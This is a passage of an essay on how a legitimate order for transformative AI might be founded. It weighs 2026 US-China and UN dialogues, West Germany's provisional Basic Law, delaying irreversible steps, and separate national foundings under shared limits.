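Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes a Chinese spokesman as saying the two countries should ensure that AI serves "the common well-being of the international community". After another summit, held in Washington in September, the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

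Only two governments take part, and about a fifth of the world's people live under them. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, describes a more modest purpose than the Chinese spokesman did. He hopes to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the governments to exchange warnings rather than agree on comprehensive rules. One suggested that a likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. If warnings were required only in such cases, neither government would have had to report the breach of the Australian health portal.

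Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the agreement holds, it could protect people in every country. But each government decides which human is involved, and most of the people who would suffer from a mistake have no say in that decision.

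The United Nations brought together a much wider group in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it as the first time that "every country has a seat at the table". Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired it, hoped that it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment" (IT-Online, *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*, 2026).

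Giving every country a seat still leaves individual people without seats of their own, and the written submissions to the dialogue suggest that this matters. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the other groups, including companies, academics and civil society, put safety first. An agenda based only on the governments' submissions would have had different priorities. Governments also disagreed with one another. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay all referred to them.

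The dialogue also covers only civilian AI, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres acknowledged in remarks reported in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026). In Miller's terms, the United Nations had the wider constituency, but its scope left out the weapons that Trump and Xi later discussed.

The dialogue's next session is due in New York in May 2027. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, the United Nations has also launched a commission on AI whose more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, but nobody from civil society. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible". If she is right, a coalition of every state could found very little, so one that could act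 would probably have to leave some out.

### Founding first and asking later

Since no candidate clearly passes all three tests, founders might set up a provisional order and ask everyone to ratify it later. West Germany began this way in 1949, when 65 delegates elected by the state parliaments wrote the Basic Law. They avoided calling it a constitution because Germans in the Soviet zone could not take part. In the preamble, the delegates claimed to act for those Germans too, and under the last article, the Basic Law would lapse once the German people had freely adopted a constitution.

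Germans never held that vote. In 1990 East Germany joined under another article, which extended the existing Basic Law to the new territory. The parliament that East Germans had elected that March approved the step by 294 votes to 62, so they had authorised unification, but they did not get to vote on the constitution that others had written for them. Similarly, the UN Charter put a review conference on the agenda after ten years if governments had not held one by then, and they still have not.

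Germany's provisional founding was a success by most standards, so a missed ratification is not always a disaster. Founders who mean to keep their promise could still make it harder to forget by having the order expire unless people renew it. This puts the burden on the founders rather than on those who want to end the order. If 45 per cent of voters want to keep the order and 55 per cent want to end it, it survives when ending it takes a two-thirds majority but lapses when renewing it takes a simple majority.

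The most serious objection is that an order backed by transformative AI could lose such a vote and carry on. Governments have always needed large numbers of people to obey them. In October 1989 the security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march, and East Germany's leader resigned nine days later. If AI systems did the policing, operated the weapons and collected the taxes, whoever controlled those systems would depend much less on anyone's obedience. Voters might also rely on the same systems to learn how well the order was working.

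Founders could try to prevent this by dividing control of the systems among several bodies, so that no single body could run the order after it had expired. They would have to do this before the founding, because afterwards the people in control would have little reason to agree. Even then, the bodies might join forces, and if all the world's weapons were under one order, there would be nobody outside it to intervene.

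### Keeping options open

Another possibility is to found nothing yet and to forbid steps that later generations could not reverse. For superintelligence, this is close to the proposal in the 2025 statement. People who wait can still build a system later, but they might be unable to undo it once it is built. Waiting would also let more people decide. Roughly 130 million people turn 18 each year, so a ten-year delay would add about 1.3 billion adults, and governments could use the time to give identity papers to people who have none.

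But those who choose to wait also decide for others. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million people alive at the start of a ten-year delay would die before they had a say. Some of them might die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. Keeping humanity's options open for ten years could also mean ten more years of dictatorship for people already living under one. Baerbock said in Geneva that "inaction also means taking a side", although Donmez reports that she was talking about governments and companies that claim neutrality when people use online platforms to incite violence.

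The UN's scientific panel on AI warned that policymakers might not get clear evidence until it was too late to use it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This is a reason to restrain dangerous systems before anyone has proved the danger, and to doubt a policy of waiting until everyone is better informed.

A narrower duty is easier to defend. It would rule out only steps that nobody could undo, such as giving one group lasting control over the world's weapons, and leave everything else to ordinary politics. Someone would still have to decide which steps were irreversible, and would need enough power to stop a government or company from taking them. A body with that much power over every country might be hard to remove, so the duty could forbid creating it.

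### Separate foundings under shared limits

Existing peoples could instead each write their own rules for a world with transformative AI and agree on a few shared limits. This would preserve much of what Song and Stilz value in bounded peoples. It would also let one country abandon a bad arrangement without persuading the rest of the world.

In 2016 the German constitutional lawyer Ingolf Pernice proposed a similar structure, which HIIG's *Democracy Without Borders* (2026) revisits. Pernice would add a global democratic layer to the existing ones, and this layer would handle only what people cannot resolve locally or nationally. He rejects a world state because it would put decisions even further from citizens. At every layer, those in power would have to trace their authority to individual citizens. The European Union already works partly in this way, with its own institutions and with rights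 that can override national law.

Pernice expected the internet to let people debate and vote across borders. HIIG calls his vision unrealised and points out that platforms now use algorithms to choose what people see, and profit from their attention. A global layer that relied on those platforms would give their owners influence over the debate about how to govern them. Pernice's demand that authority come from citizens is stricter than a rule that recognises existing states, since many governments could not meet it. If every existing state could found its own order, people living under a dictatorship would get whatever order the dictator chose.

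The shared limits are the harder part. If each of 193 states independently had a 1 per cent chance of breaking them in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 86 per cent. If only five states could build the dangerous systems, it would be about 5 per cent. Separate foundings would therefore be much safer if very few states had the technology, but everyone else would then depend on the restraint of those few. An enforcer strong enough to hold even the most powerful states to the limits would have power over all of humanity, and would need the worldwide authorisation that separate peoples had hoped to do without.
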